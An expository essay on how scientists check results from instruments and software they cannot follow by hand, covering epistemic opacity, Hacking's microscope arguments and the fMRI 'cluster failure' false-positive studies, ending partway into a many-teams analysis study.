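# How People Check Scientific Results from Instruments and Programs They Cannot Follow

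## What it takes to check a result no one can work out by hand

Scientists accept many results that no person could obtain with the unaided senses or with pencil and paper. Microscopes show structures too small for the eye to see, climate programs calculate sea levels a century ahead, and neural networks (programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting many internal settings) sort particle collisions and suggest diagnoses to doctors. Instruments and programs go wrong, so the people who use these results have to decide which ones to believe. One common fault is the artefact, a feature of the output that comes from the instrument or its software rather than from the thing being studied.

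A check, or validation, is a procedure that would probably have exposed a result as wrong if it were wrong. The philosopher Wendy Parker, drawing on Deborah Mayo's idea of a "severe test", argues that one should ask whether a computer simulation would have been unlikely to give its result if the hypothesis at issue were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised 2026) reports her complaint that much evaluation of simulations does little more than set output and observations side by side. A model can pass such a comparison just because its builders adjusted it until it matched.

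### How a result can outrun a person

The most familiar barrier is that people cannot observe the object with their senses. Some instruments do not even produce anything a person can look at. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) gives the examples of radio telescopes and scanning tunnelling microscopes, whose output has to pass through other instruments before a person can interpret it.

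A computation can also be too long to check by hand, even if each step is a sum that a child could do. LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer ranked first on the TOP500 list, reached 2.198 exaflops on a standard benchmark, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). One exaflop is 10^18 calculations a second. A person reading through one second of a one-exaflop machine's work, at one step a second and without sleep, would need 10^18 seconds. That is about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

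Finally, a machine may store information in a form that no human uses. Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* describes medical programs that reach a diagnosis by weighing hundreds or thousands of tiny factors spread over artificial neurons. Someone with every number and plenty of time would still find nothing that resembles a doctor's reasons. This problem is different from a computation being too long to follow. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells changes according to a few simple rules, and anyone can read the grid at any moment, but it is very hard to understand how its patterns arise.

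People get round these barriers by examining a human-readable intermediary, such as an image, a confidence score, a formal statement or an explanation in words, instead of the full process. Even a complete record of the process would not be enough. In an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, quoted by Humphreys, a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, but nobody could find the water's temperature or turbulence in it without already having those concepts and a way to extract them. Someone has to construct the intermediary, and can get it wrong. Creel discusses LIME, a program that explains the verdicts of other programs. It probes the diagnostic system from outside and fits a much simpler model to the system's behaviour on cases close to one patient's. The doctor then reads an explanation that the original system never contained in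 that form. The explanation may be a good approximation for those cases and a poor one for others, so the intermediary needs its own check.

### Two definitions of opacity

Humphreys calls the underlying condition epistemic opacity. Loosely, a process is opaque to a person who cannot inspect and verify the steps that matter. More exactly, it is opaque to a person X at time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. By that definition, a refrigerator is opaque to most of its owners, though a repair course would change that. Humphreys therefore added a stronger notion, *essential* opacity. A process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all those elements. He holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans.

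Humphreys uses the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the problem that people have to understand and evaluate computational methods that exceed their own abilities. He says philosophers from Locke to Quine almost always put human knowers at the centre of their theories. He thinks this no longer fits a growing number of scientific fields, because there are now "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities".

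Claus Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds the definition unclear because it does not settle what counts as a relevant element. If the elements are large, such as the state of a simulated climate at a given date, a scientist can know them all, and the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every one of them matters. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, had already revised the definition. They treat the process as a justification of its result, and call it opaque to a person who lacks access to the steps of that justification and cannot survey them all.

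Beisbart grants that this is clearer but thinks it too narrow. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every computation in a simulation and has verified each one. She can be sure that the result follows from the model, but she may still be unable to say why it came out as it did, or what would have happened if one step had gone differently. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists, having set it up and run it for the first time, find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. His main example is HadCM3, a climate model of the British Met Office, which projected a global sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. To understand that figure, a scientist would have to be able to infer how it would change if clouds were treated differently, or what change would bring it down to 0.32 metres. The equations are too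 hard for anyone to do this by reasoning alone. Scientists can and do rerun the model with altered settings, but each run takes computing time, and the experience they gain mostly tells them the direction of a change, not its size.

The two definitions describe different problems. Susan has established that the result is correct but does not understand it. Because a check tests whether a result is correct, opacity in Humphreys's sense hinders checking more directly, while opacity in Beisbart's sense hinders explanation. The two are still related in practice because, as Beisbart points out, a person who understands why an outcome arose is better placed to find a bug.

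### Algorithm, code and run

Creel argues that scientists need not choose between seeing everything and seeing nothing. She distinguishes three levels at which a program can be transparent:

| Level | What a person knows | Example of trouble at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm ("functional transparency") | The high-level rules that turn input into output | A neural network has learned its rules from data, and nobody can state them |
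| Code ("structural transparency") | How the written program carries out those rules | A library function returns a number without doing the calculation the programmer expected |
| Run ("run transparency") | What happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data | Cosmic rays flip stored bits in a balloon-borne telescope |

Understanding a program at one level does not guarantee understanding it at another. A patient person could trace how every neuron in a small neural network responds to a new picture, and so predict how the network will classify it, without being able to say what rule the network follows or how much each neuron contributed. Likewise, studying the algorithm would never reveal that a cosmic ray had flipped a bit during one flight. Creel also corrects Humphreys, who had described computations as too fast for people to follow. She says the obstacle is the program's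 size and complexity rather than its speed, because a program can leave a log for people to read later.

In one of her cases, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. The results differed, and while tracking down the differences, the team found coding errors that the field hadn't known about, even though both packages were widely used and people could read their code.

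### Opacity that better practice would remove

Newman (2015) argues in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* that when large simulations are opaque, it is because their builders ignored established methods of software engineering. Scientists often extend a model over many years with kludges, patches that make it work for no principled reason and that nobody fully understands. Newman calls the extra work these shortcuts cause later "technical debt". He cites a study of one large, long-lived software system in which defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects within a single component, and were 6 to 8 times more likely to persist from one release to the next. A well-designed program consists of manageable parts with clean boundaries, so people can find errors in it without checking every possible path. On this view,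 the opacity is real but avoidable, and it makes no sense to treat a badly built program as a higher authority.

Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also produces opacity. Programmers deliberately hide the inner details of one component from the people who work on the next, because otherwise nobody could build a large program. A program can also have too many paths to test one by one. Sixty yes-or-no branches in sequence allow more than 10^18 paths. John Symons and Jack Horner, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argue that testing a sample of the paths cannot safely replace testing them all, because ordinary statistical methods cannot be relied on to describe how errors are distributed in software.

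Newman seems right about much hand-written scientific code. Judging by his figures, tidier code would probably make many errors easier to find. His remedy helps much less with a neural network, because the numbers that make it opaque come from training, and no programmer could have written them more cleanly.

### Following, testing and trusting

A person can check a result by confirming each step of the process that produced it. Where that is impossible, they may still be able to test what the process produces. The usual method is a known-answer test, which means running the instrument on data for which the correct result is known and seeing whether it produces that result. Engineers who build simulations divide this work into verification and validation. In verification, they check whether the program solves its equations accurately enough, either by testing it on equations with known solutions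 or by making the calculation finer and seeing whether the output stops changing much. In validation, a term they use more narrowly than it is used above, they check whether the equations describe the real system well enough for the purpose.

Scientists tend to use simulations where solutions are unknown and observations are sparse, so they have to rely on a program's good record on easy cases to justify believing its results on hard ones. Some philosophers accept this. Durán and Formanek, who call their view computational reliabilism, argue that people may believe a program's results if they can show that the program is reliable, even if nobody can follow it.

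The remaining option is to trust a source, as people did before computers. In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) considers an expert who has evidence for a claim and a layperson who has none, but who has good reasons to think that the expert carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig argues that it is then rational for the layperson to believe the claim, even if he or she could not understand the evidence. He adds that people who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

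Hardwig then shows that scientists are laypeople when it comes to one another's work. He uses a 1983 particle physics article with 99 authors, which reported 47 "charm events", traces of a short-lived kind of particle. William Bugg, a co-author, told him that building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data perhaps 50 more. Five groups then searched more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events. One group, with about a third of the data, spent some 60 person-years on its share. That makes about 160 person-years, or four working lives, before counting the other four groups. Many of the co-authors would not have known how a given number in the article was produced. Bugg also expected a better technique to supersede the measurement within three years, so the result would be obsolete long before one physicist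 could finish the work alone. The dependence Hardwig describes comes from the division of labour and would exist even if the team had not run its measurements through computers.

Hardwig argues that either people can know things "vicariously", without possessing the evidence, or the community knows them and no individual in it does. Ben Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects the premise that the layperson has no evidence, so he can accept that laypeople depend on experts without accepting the paradox. Who is right makes little difference to checking, since on either account the belief is only as good as the grounds for relying on the expert.

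In *Science beyond individual understanding*, Michael Nielsen (2008) contrasts Edwin Hubble's discovery in the 1920s that the universe is expanding with discoveries at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Hubble could master the telescope, the spectroscopy and the physics behind his discovery, but nobody masters everything behind a discovery at the collider. Many physicists understand what the Higgs particle is, but no single physicist knows the full justification for saying that it exists.

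When scientists relied on colleagues in the charm experiment, some person had followed each part of the work and could answer questions about it, but there may be no such person for a long computation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Symons and Ramón Alvarado add that a program is not trustworthy just because its makers or the mathematics it uses are. It needs a record of getting results right, as a stranger would before anyone trusted their sums. Eric Schliesser's *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) considers what happens after a failure. Air-crash investigators use flight recorders and reassembled wreckage to find a cause. With a large language model, a neural network that generates text, they might establish that its output contributed to an accident and still be unsure which instructions or internal states led to that output.

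For any result of this kind, we can ask what people checked, what intermediary they used to check it, and what they still took on trust. In the charm experiment, the physicists checked whether each apparent decay was a genuine charm decay. They discarded those that photons or known particles could explain, which left 37 of the 47 events. Their intermediary was a photograph of tracks in a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid hydrogen in which charged particles leave visible trails. They took on trust equipment that few of them could have built, and each of the five groups relied on the other four for most of the counting.

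## Microscopes and the difference between structure and artefact

Nobody can check a microscope image by comparing it with an unaided view of the same thing. Someone who doubts what they see through binoculars can usually walk up to the object and look at it, but a blood platelet, one of the cell fragments that help blood to clot, is only a few thousandths of a millimetre across, too small to see with the naked eye. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen drew this contrast in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He argued that people could in principle travel to Jupiter and look at its moons with the naked eye, but could not shrink to the size of a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, to look at it.

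In 1873 the physicist Ernst Abbe explained that fine detail in a specimen diffracts light, bending some of it away at various angles. To show the detail, the lens has to collect at least the first of the bent beams along with the light that went straight through, and the image forms where these waves recombine. In "Microscopes", a chapter of his book *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Ian Hacking quotes a president of the Royal Microscopical Society who concluded from Abbe's work that microscopic and ordinary vision could not be compared. The chapter, which reworks Hacking's 1981 paper "Do We See Through a Microscope?", is about how biologists tell real structures from artefacts when they can never look at the specimen directly.

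### Why early users had reason to doubt

Hacking counts about eight main optical faults in a simple light microscope. Grinding a lens by rubbing gives it a spherical surface, which focuses light from its edge at a different point from light near its centre, so a point in the specimen becomes a smear. Glass also bends red and blue light by different amounts, so a sharp red image may lie on top of a blue blur. Newton wrote that nobody could build a microscope free of this second fault, and for a long time few people tried.

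In 1800 Xavier Bichat, whom many regard as the founder of histology (the study of tissues), would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. He wrote that when people observe in obscure conditions, each sees in his own way. Hacking thinks the ban was sensible, because microscopes at the time mostly showed the faults of their optics. The globules that biologists saw in living material were artefacts, but biologists were still debating whether they were real in the 1860s.

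Better lenses removed much of this trouble, but the dyes introduced at about the same time caused a new kind. Most living matter is transparent, and the new aniline dyes made microbes and much else visible. Most of these dyes are also strong poisons, so the user is probably looking at a dead and damaged cell, and the damage may have produced some of the structures in it. Artefacts can therefore come from the preparation of the specimen as well as from the optics. Those from preparation are harder to detect because the false structure is physically present on the slide, so even a perfect microscope would show it.

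### Interfering with the specimen

Hacking complains that philosophers picture a microscope as a box with a hole to peer through. Biologists learn to see with one by doing things to the specimen. His example is injecting fluid into a chosen part of a cell. The microscopist watches a tiny glass needle, which she made under the microscope, jerk through the cell wall. She then turns a screw on a plunger large enough to see and handle without an instrument, and fluid oozes out of the needle's tip. If she is clumsy, the cell bursts and she must start again with another.

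This works as a check because it connects an action on the bench with a specific change in the image. If the cell wall were only a flaw in the lens, we would not expect it to give way when the needle reached it, and turning the screw would not make fluid appear on the far side. The test is less good at finding artefacts of preparation, because a needle would also push aside a lump that a chemical had created in the cell beforehand.

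### Dense bodies and the argument from coincidence

The second argument comes from Hacking's first experience in a laboratory. Low-powered electron microscopes, which form images with a beam of electrons instead of light, show small dark dots in blood platelets. Biologists called the dots "dense bodies", meaning only that electrons do not pass through them easily. The dots might have played a part in how blood works, or the electron microscope might have produced them. Richard Skaer, who was teaching Hacking, expected to prove that they were artefacts.

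Skaer mounted platelets on a tiny metal grid whose squares were marked with letters, and photographed them with the electron microscope. He then prepared specimens with striking arrangements of dots for a fluorescence microscope, which shows light that a dye in the specimen re-emits at a new wavelength. He used the letters to confirm that both pictures showed the same part of the same cell. The dots lay in exactly the same places in both, and within five minutes of examining the finished pictures he knew that he had been wrong. The medical review *Platelet δ-Storage Pool Disease* credits Skaer and his colleagues with the first such pairing of the two methods for dense bodies, in 1981, and calls it a technical feat for its time. Biologists have since refined the landmarks. *Two microscopes are better than one* describes how Kukulski and colleagues scattered plastic spheres visible in both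 kinds of microscope. They could often match positions to within 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), compared with about 500 in earlier work.

The two pictures of a platelet depend on different chemicals. According to the Cell Image Library, dense bodies block electrons because they contain calcium. The library holds an electron micrograph of them in a platelet not treated with a fixative. Lau, Ferreira and colleagues explain in *Flow cytometry for the diagnosis of hereditary deficiency of platelet dense granules* that mepacrine, the dye Skaer used, binds to adenine nucleotides. Since the bodies appear under the electron microscope without any dye, the dye cannot have created them.

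Hacking says it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if two unrelated physical processes kept producing identical patterns that were artefacts. How unlikely this is depends on whether the methods are independent, meaning that their likely errors do not share a cause. If two independent methods each show a given false pattern with probability 0.1, both will show it with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01.

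Now suppose that both methods begin by soaking the cells in the same chemical, and that this step alone has a 0.05 probability of producing the false pattern in both. Each method still shows the false pattern one time in ten overall, and its own separate faults account for the rest. The probability that both show it is now about 0.053, more than five times as high as before. The table converts these probabilities into odds, assuming that a real structure would always show up and that, before anyone looked, the pattern was as likely to be real as false.

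| What shows the pattern | Probability of this if the pattern is false | Odds that the pattern is real |
|---|---|---|
| One method | 0.1 | 10 to 1 |
| Two methods with independent faults | 0.01 | 100 to 1 |
| Two methods with a shared cause of error | about 0.053 | about 19 to 1 |

A third independent method would raise the odds to 1,000 to 1. But if every further method used the same soaking step, even a hundred of them could not raise the odds above 20 to 1, because the step would give them all the same false result one time in twenty.

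Skaer's evidence was better than these figures suggest in one respect. He matched an arrangement of dots, and unrelated faults would rarely produce the same arrangement. If each picture contained five dots and each dot could fall in any of 100 places, two random arrangements would coincide about once in 75 million tries. The detail of the match therefore makes chance a very poor explanation, but it doesn't count against a shared cause, which could reproduce a complicated arrangement as easily as a simple one. The evidence against a shared cause is the difference between calcium and nucleotides, and the fact that one of the methods needed no dye.

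Electron microscopists first saw mesosomes, bag-shaped membranes, in Gram-positive bacteria. For 15 years, researchers treated images of specimens prepared in various ways as evidence that mesosomes existed, but they finally concluded that the preparation techniques had created the membranes. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that this episode counts against using agreement between different methods, which philosophers call "robustness", as a test of what is real. Sylvia Culp's *Defending Robustness* (1994) defends the test, using mesosomes as its case. *Mesosomes* (1999) checks Culp's principles against the same episode and finds that the microbiologists argued from the reliability of their experimental processes.

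The case shows that people can be wrong for a long time about how varied their methods are. It does not refute Hacking's argument, because he asks for unrelated physical processes and these researchers were varying how they prepared specimens for one kind of instrument. *Bacterial TEM*, a review of electron microscopy of bacteria, warns that methods involving dehydration and metal stains can generate misleading artefacts, and uses mesosomes to illustrate how newer methods changed biologists' understanding. One technique that leaves out the suspect step is better evidence than several that repeat it. The same caution applies when several teams agree on an image they all computed from the same data, as happened with the first picture of a black hole.

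Hacking does not say that agreement is conclusive. On a hot day, a driver who sees dark patches on the road from several angles, always in the same place, will usually be right to conclude that they are puddles and not a mirage.

### A grid whose shape people already know

Hacking's third argument uses a lettered grid. Its makers draw a large grid in pen and ink, with a letter in the corner of each square, and shrink it photographically. They then deposit metal on it to make a disc barely visible to the naked eye. Almost any kind of microscope shows the same lines and letters on the disc as in the original drawing. Hacking says that anyone who still doubted that the disc was a labelled grid would have to believe in a demon that deceives microscopists.

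This is a known-answer test, with the ink drawing as the answer. In a reply published in 1985, van Fraassen called the argument circular. We can trust the image only if the shrinking preserved the shape, and the image is part of our evidence that it did. Hacking leaves himself open to this objection by saying that we know the manufacturing process is reliable because we can check its products with a microscope.

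The reasoning is circular, but this is less damaging than it looks. If the shrinking had spoiled the letters, a dozen kinds of microscope, working by different physical means, would all have had to distort the image in exactly the way that restored the original drawing. People can also inspect the early stages of the reduction by eye, and nothing about photography suggests that it should begin to fail just when the letters become too small to see. A more practical limit is that the metal grid does not have to be dried, dyed or preserved as a cell would be. Those preparations can create false structures, so a microscope that shows every letter correctly may still show a false structure in a cell.

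### Van Fraassen's reply

Van Fraassen's general view, constructive empiricism, holds that science aims at theories that are correct about everything people can observe, and that someone who accepts a theory need not believe what it says about the rest. By "observe" he means perceive without instruments. *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001) proposes that people think of microscopes as engines that create new things to see, rather than as windows onto an invisible world.

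Van Fraassen compares microscope images to rainbows. Many people can see a rainbow at once, and a camera can record it, but observers in different places locate it in different parts of the sky, and there is no coloured arch in any of those places. He calls such things "public hallucinations". He admits that a microscope image differs from a rainbow because we can consistently think of it as a picture of a real object, but he denies that we must. When a tree is reflected in a lake, we can look at both the tree and its reflection and measure how they correspond. With a microscope image of a paramecium, he says, people only postulate the correspondence.

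He explains the agreement between two microscopes in the same way. In the 1985 reply he suggested that scientists may have adjusted one instrument until it matched the other, which would make their agreement unsurprising. If they have not, it is enough to say that two similar mechanisms produced similar images from the same specimen. *Van Fraassen on microscopy* (Feser, 2026) quotes the later version of the view, from a 2008 book, which holds that instruments are informative because of "our latching onto significant regularities in the phenomena". On this account, Skaer found a dependable regularity in pictures and did not have to believe in dense bodies.

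The suggestion about adjustment is a good one, and scientists can investigate it. Agreement is not evidence if a technician tuned the second microscope until it reproduced the first one's image. But Skaer probably did not do this, because he wanted the pictures to disagree. As for the other suggestion, if the dots match because the specimen is the same, then the pattern depends on something in the specimen and is not produced by each microscope separately. That is most of what a biologist means by saying that the dots are not artefacts of the instrument. Van Fraassen can still withhold belief that the thing in the specimen has the shape and arrangement that the image shows. It is then hard to explain why two such different processes keep producing the same arrangement, but he does not think that anyone is obliged to accept the best available explanation.

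Other critics question the special place van Fraassen gives to the naked eye. Feser points out that a person wearing spectacles looks at the books on a shelf, not at an image in the lenses, and thinks a microscope is a similar case. But the wearer can take the spectacles off and walk over to the shelf, which weakens the comparison. *Experience Generalized* (2025) has a better argument, that human vision is itself prone to illusions and so makes a poor standard for anything else. People trust what they see because a physical process connects them with the object, and an instrument can supply such a connection too. Early radar sets, for instance, showed a distant object as a blip that looked nothing like it, but the blip's height on the screen told the operator how far away the object was. A related chapter, *Constructive empiricism*, concludes that van Fraassen is really a sceptic.

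William Seager, in *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality*, calls van Fraassen's reply to Hacking "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying", which seems fair. In practice, Hacking and van Fraassen are closer than their slogans suggest. Hacking grants that someone could count everything visible in a light microscope as observable and keep the rest of van Fraassen's philosophy. Van Fraassen says he does not much mind conceding the point about the light microscope, provided that people agree with him about the electron microscope. A follower of his would also have as much reason as anyone to vary the preparation of a bacterium, since a pattern that disappears when the chemicals change is not a dependable regularity. The dispute is about what people may conclude when such a check succeeds.

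### How much theory the checks need

Hacking argues that microscopists have reasons to believe their images besides a theory of optics. If they relied on the theory alone, every check would be as doubtful as the theory. People need theory to build a microscope, he says, but not to use one. Few biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist, and they learn by practice to ignore, for example, the false fringes that an interference microscope puts around objects. Before Abbe, people were right to believe much of what they saw, although their account of how the microscope worked was wrong.

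Hacking adds a story he heard from the philosopher Heinz Post about the field emission microscope, which produced pictures of large molecules. Scientists at first believed the pictures were essentially shadows. They later decided they were seeing diffraction effects, but kept trusting the pictures. The story proves less than Hacking wants. The chemist August Kekulé had proposed in 1865 that benzene molecules are rings, and the pictures appeared to confirm it. People may have kept trusting them because they already had other grounds for expecting rings.

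The argument from coincidence also needs some theory. A technician can see that the dots match without knowing any physics, but judging that the two methods are unlikely to go wrong in the same way requires some knowledge of calcium, dyes and electron beams. This knowledge can be fairly rough. A person needs to know what each instrument responds to and what happened to the specimen beforehand, but doesn't need to follow Abbe's mathematics. The researchers who believed in mesosomes could have understood electron optics perfectly and still been wrong, because the error came from how the specimens were prepared.

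People need a different sort of theory to say what a structure is. Skaer's pictures established that platelets contain dense bodies, but biochemists had to find out what the bodies were. Hacking recalls that in 1947 *Life* magazine printed an electron micrograph on its cover as the first photograph of the gene. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent later remarked that this title made no sense, because nobody then knew enough about genes to say what a picture of one would show.

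Users of some newer microscopes cannot so easily leave the optics to the manufacturer. In ptychography, which *Experience Generalized* describes, the instrument records many slightly shifted patterns of light from the specimen, each of which looks like a blur. A computer combines them into a clear image by calculating how the light waves must have been aligned. The method can work with poor lenses or none, but it requires complete trust in an algorithm, which "unnerves quite a lot of scientists", according to a handbook article by Rodenburg and Maiden that the chapter quotes. Post's scientists could change their theory and keep their pictures, but this would be much harder with ptychography because the software uses the theory to calculate the picture.

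## Brain-scan software tested on data with nothing to find

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) also relies on software to calculate the picture, usually a grey brain with coloured patches marking where activity seemed to change while people in the scanner did a task. Researchers cannot look inside a healthy volunteer's head to check that the patches are in the right places. They had published tens of thousands of fMRI papers before anyone used real scans to thoroughly test the statistics behind group studies. The test showed that popular programs often reported activity where there was none to find.

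### From a radio signal to a coloured map

The scanner holds the head in a strong magnetic field and sends radio pulses into it. Hydrogen atoms in the tissue give off faint radio signals, and about every two seconds a computer converts these into a three-dimensional image made of voxels, boxes about three millimetres across. *Neuroimaging Endpoints in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* explains that neurons need energy when they fire, so more blood flows to them and the proportion of oxygen-rich blood in that area rises. Blood with and without oxygen has different magnetic properties, so the radio signal changes slightly. The scanner therefore measures a change in the blood that comes some seconds after the neurons fire.

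Researchers then preprocess the images. *Neurofunctional Segmentation Shifts in the Hippocampus* gives a typical list of steps. The team removed everything that was not brain, corrected for head movement and for differences in when the scanner recorded each slice, and filtered out slow drifts. They also smoothed the images, blending each voxel with its neighbours, and fitted every brain to a standard template.

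The program then runs a statistical test at every voxel. It predicts how the signal would rise and fall if that voxel responded to the task, and measures how closely the recorded signal matches the prediction. It then combines the results from everyone in the study. Researchers use a one-sample test to check whether a group responds on average, and a two-sample test to check whether two groups respond differently.

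Analysing a brain scan involves roughly 50,000 tests, one for each voxel, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*. If a researcher accepted every voxel with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that noise alone would give so strong a result less than one time in twenty, about 2,500 voxels would pass in a brain that was not responding to the task. Researchers therefore try to keep the familywise error rate, the probability of even one false positive anywhere in the brain, at 5%. The simplest way is to divide 0.05 by the number of tests, so that each voxel must reach a p-value of one in a million. This misses many real effects because it treats neighbouring voxels as separate tests, when their signals tend to rise and fall together.

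Most researchers test clusters of adjoining voxels instead. They choose a cluster-defining threshold, such as p = 0.01, and keep the voxels that pass it. The program then calculates whether each remaining cluster is too large to be noise. This calculation depends on how large clusters in pure noise tend to be, which depends on how closely the noise in one voxel resembles the noise in voxels further away. The common programs used a formula that assumes this resemblance falls off with distance along a particular bell-shaped curve, and does so in the same way all over the brain.

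### Three million studies of nothing

Researchers had mostly tested these methods on simulated data, because scanning is expensive. In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson point out that the noise from a living person in a scanner is very hard to simulate. If researchers simulated noise with the same bell-shaped curve that the program assumed, the program would also appear to work well, because the simulated data would be based on the same mistaken assumption.

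By then, however, an open-data project had published scans of many volunteers resting in the scanner. For *Cluster failure* (2016), the same three researchers analysed scans of 499 healthy people from Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu as if they had been doing a task. They invented timetables, such as ten seconds of "activity" followed by ten seconds of rest, and drew 20 or 40 people at random for each pretend study. Nobody had followed the timetable, so no part of the brain should have responded to it. They also split people at random into two groups, which should not have differed. They ran 1,000 such studies for each combination of settings, about three million group analyses in all, using SPM, FSL and AFNI, the three most common packages.

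This is a known-answer test in which the right answer is "nothing". A sound method would still report a cluster in about 5% of the studies, and in 1,000 tries chance would seldom move that rate outside 3.6% to 6.4%. The packages stayed within the 5% limit when they tested voxels singly, and were often too cautious. Their rates were several times higher than 5% when they tested clusters with a threshold of 0.01. The table gives some of the rates and converts them into odds, assuming, as for the microscopes, that a real effect is always detected and had a 50% chance of existing before the test.

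| Analysis | Studies with a false cluster | Odds that a reported cluster is real |
|---|---|---|
| What the programs promised | 5% | 20 to 1 |
| SPM, two groups, Beijing scans | 13–20% | 5 to 8 to 1 |
| FSL, two groups, Beijing scans | 14–18% | 6 to 7 to 1 |
| AFNI, two groups, Beijing scans | 23–31% | 3 to 4 to 1 |
| FSL, one group, Oulu scans (the worst case) | 70% | 1.4 to 1 |

The 70% rate became the best-known result. In *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al.* (2017), Eklund and his colleagues say they quoted the highest rate to show how severe the problem could be, and agree that it gave too pessimistic a view. With a stricter threshold of 0.001, the rates were much closer to 5%, though almost always above it. Many researchers used the strict threshold but accepted any cluster of ten or more voxels, without calculating how often noise would produce one. This popular rule of thumb did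 worse than most of the formulas. In the 2015 version of the test, it gave a false cluster in 50% to 90% of studies with every tool but one.

To find the cause, the team measured how the noise in different voxels was correlated. The correlation fell with distance much more slowly than the bell-shaped curve the formula assumed, so noise formed larger clusters than the formula predicted, and the programs reported some of them as activity. A lax threshold lets through wider clusters, which depend more on correlations between distant voxels. This would explain why the results were worse at a threshold of 0.01.

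The team also tried a permutation test, which needs no such formula. To compare two groups, a researcher randomly shuffles people between them many times and notes the largest cluster each time. The original cluster counts only if it is larger than 95% of these. Shuffling doesn't change the noise in each scan, so the test accounts for the noise's real shape. Its false positive rate was about 5% for every comparison between groups. The test was less accurate for single groups, where the researcher instead flips the sign of randomly chosen people's results. This method works only if the noise is symmetrical.

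False clusters appeared most often in the posterior cingulate, a region of cortex near the midline, and least often in white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions. A cluster in white matter would have looked more suspicious, so people looking at a coloured map would not have noticed the fault.

### The bug and the 40,000 studies

While investigating AFNI's high false-positive rates, Eklund and his colleagues found a bug in the function that calculates how large a cluster must be. In one example, correcting it only reduced the rate from 31.0% to 27.1%. Much of the press blamed a programming error for the whole problem, and *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) collected headlines saying that a "bug" had put 15 years of brain research in doubt. Eklund and his colleagues say they could not have found the bug if AFNI's code had been closed. Reading the code would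 have helped less in finding the main fault, because a program can correctly carry out an unsuitable formula.

The paper also misled people by suggesting that its results called some 40,000 studies into question, when that number was an estimate of the whole fMRI literature. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols calls it the one number he regrets and makes a rough new estimate. He estimates that 80% of the papers contained original data, that 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, and that 79% of those tested clusters, which comes to about 15,000 papers. Roughly 3,500 of them used a threshold of 0.01 or laxer. Another 13,000 apparently did not correct for multiple tests at all, which is arguably a bigger problem than the one the paper was about. The journal at first declined to print a correction, saying it concerned interpretation and not fact, but later agreed.

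Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, put the number at about 2,500 out of 23,000 studies, but they do not say that all of these are wrong. A large cluster with a p-value far below 0.05 might well still be significant in a better analysis, while one just below 0.05 deserves great scepticism. Nobody can recheck most of the studies, because the researchers did not share their data.

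### Whether the scans were really empty

The test depends on the scans containing nothing to find, which some critics disputed. Scott Slotnick argued that scans of resting people do contain something, because a set of brain regions called the default network is active when the mind is unoccupied. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson answered him in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data* (2017). Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston worried that, because everyone in a pretend study had the same timetable, people might have behaved alike at the same moments.

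The 2018 paper tested this by giving each person a different random timetable, and false positives did not become rarer. According to the paper, the slow fall-off in resemblance also appears in scans of phantoms, which are test objects with no brain in them. Together, these findings make it unlikely that stray thoughts caused the main fault.

The scans did contain something to find, though. The permutation test had done badly on single groups, particularly with the Oulu scans, and the team traced this to signals near large veins, especially one that runs along the top of the brain. By chance, the random timetables matched these signals in many people at once. The team then cleaned the scans with a program that splits each one into components and discards those it classifies as noise. This cleaning, combined with a test that looked for decreases as well as increases, brought the permutation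 test's false-positive rate to about 5% at all three sites, although for Oulu the team first had to retrain the program on that site's own scans. The same cleaning did not bring the rate for FSL's formula down to 5%, so the team could separate the fault in the test data from the fault in the software.

In *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, Flandin and Friston also object that the formula fails only with a lax threshold, and that this was already well known and follows from the theory. This is a fair defence of the theory, but less so of how people used it, since FSL used a lax threshold, 0.01, by default.

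Scans with nothing to find can also make a method look better than it is. FLAME1, an option in FSL, produced very few false positives on the resting scans. It estimates how much true responses vary from person to person, and it tends to overestimate this when the true responses are all zero, which makes it cautious. When the team compared groups with equal average responses to a real task, FLAME1 gave as many false positives as FSL's ordinary method.

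### Seventy analyses of the same scans

In an ordinary study nobody knows the right answer. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) examined how much the answer in such a study depends on who analyzes the data. They gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people accepting or refusing gambles with an even chance of winning or losing money. Each team had up to 100 days to say whether the scans supported each of nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions.

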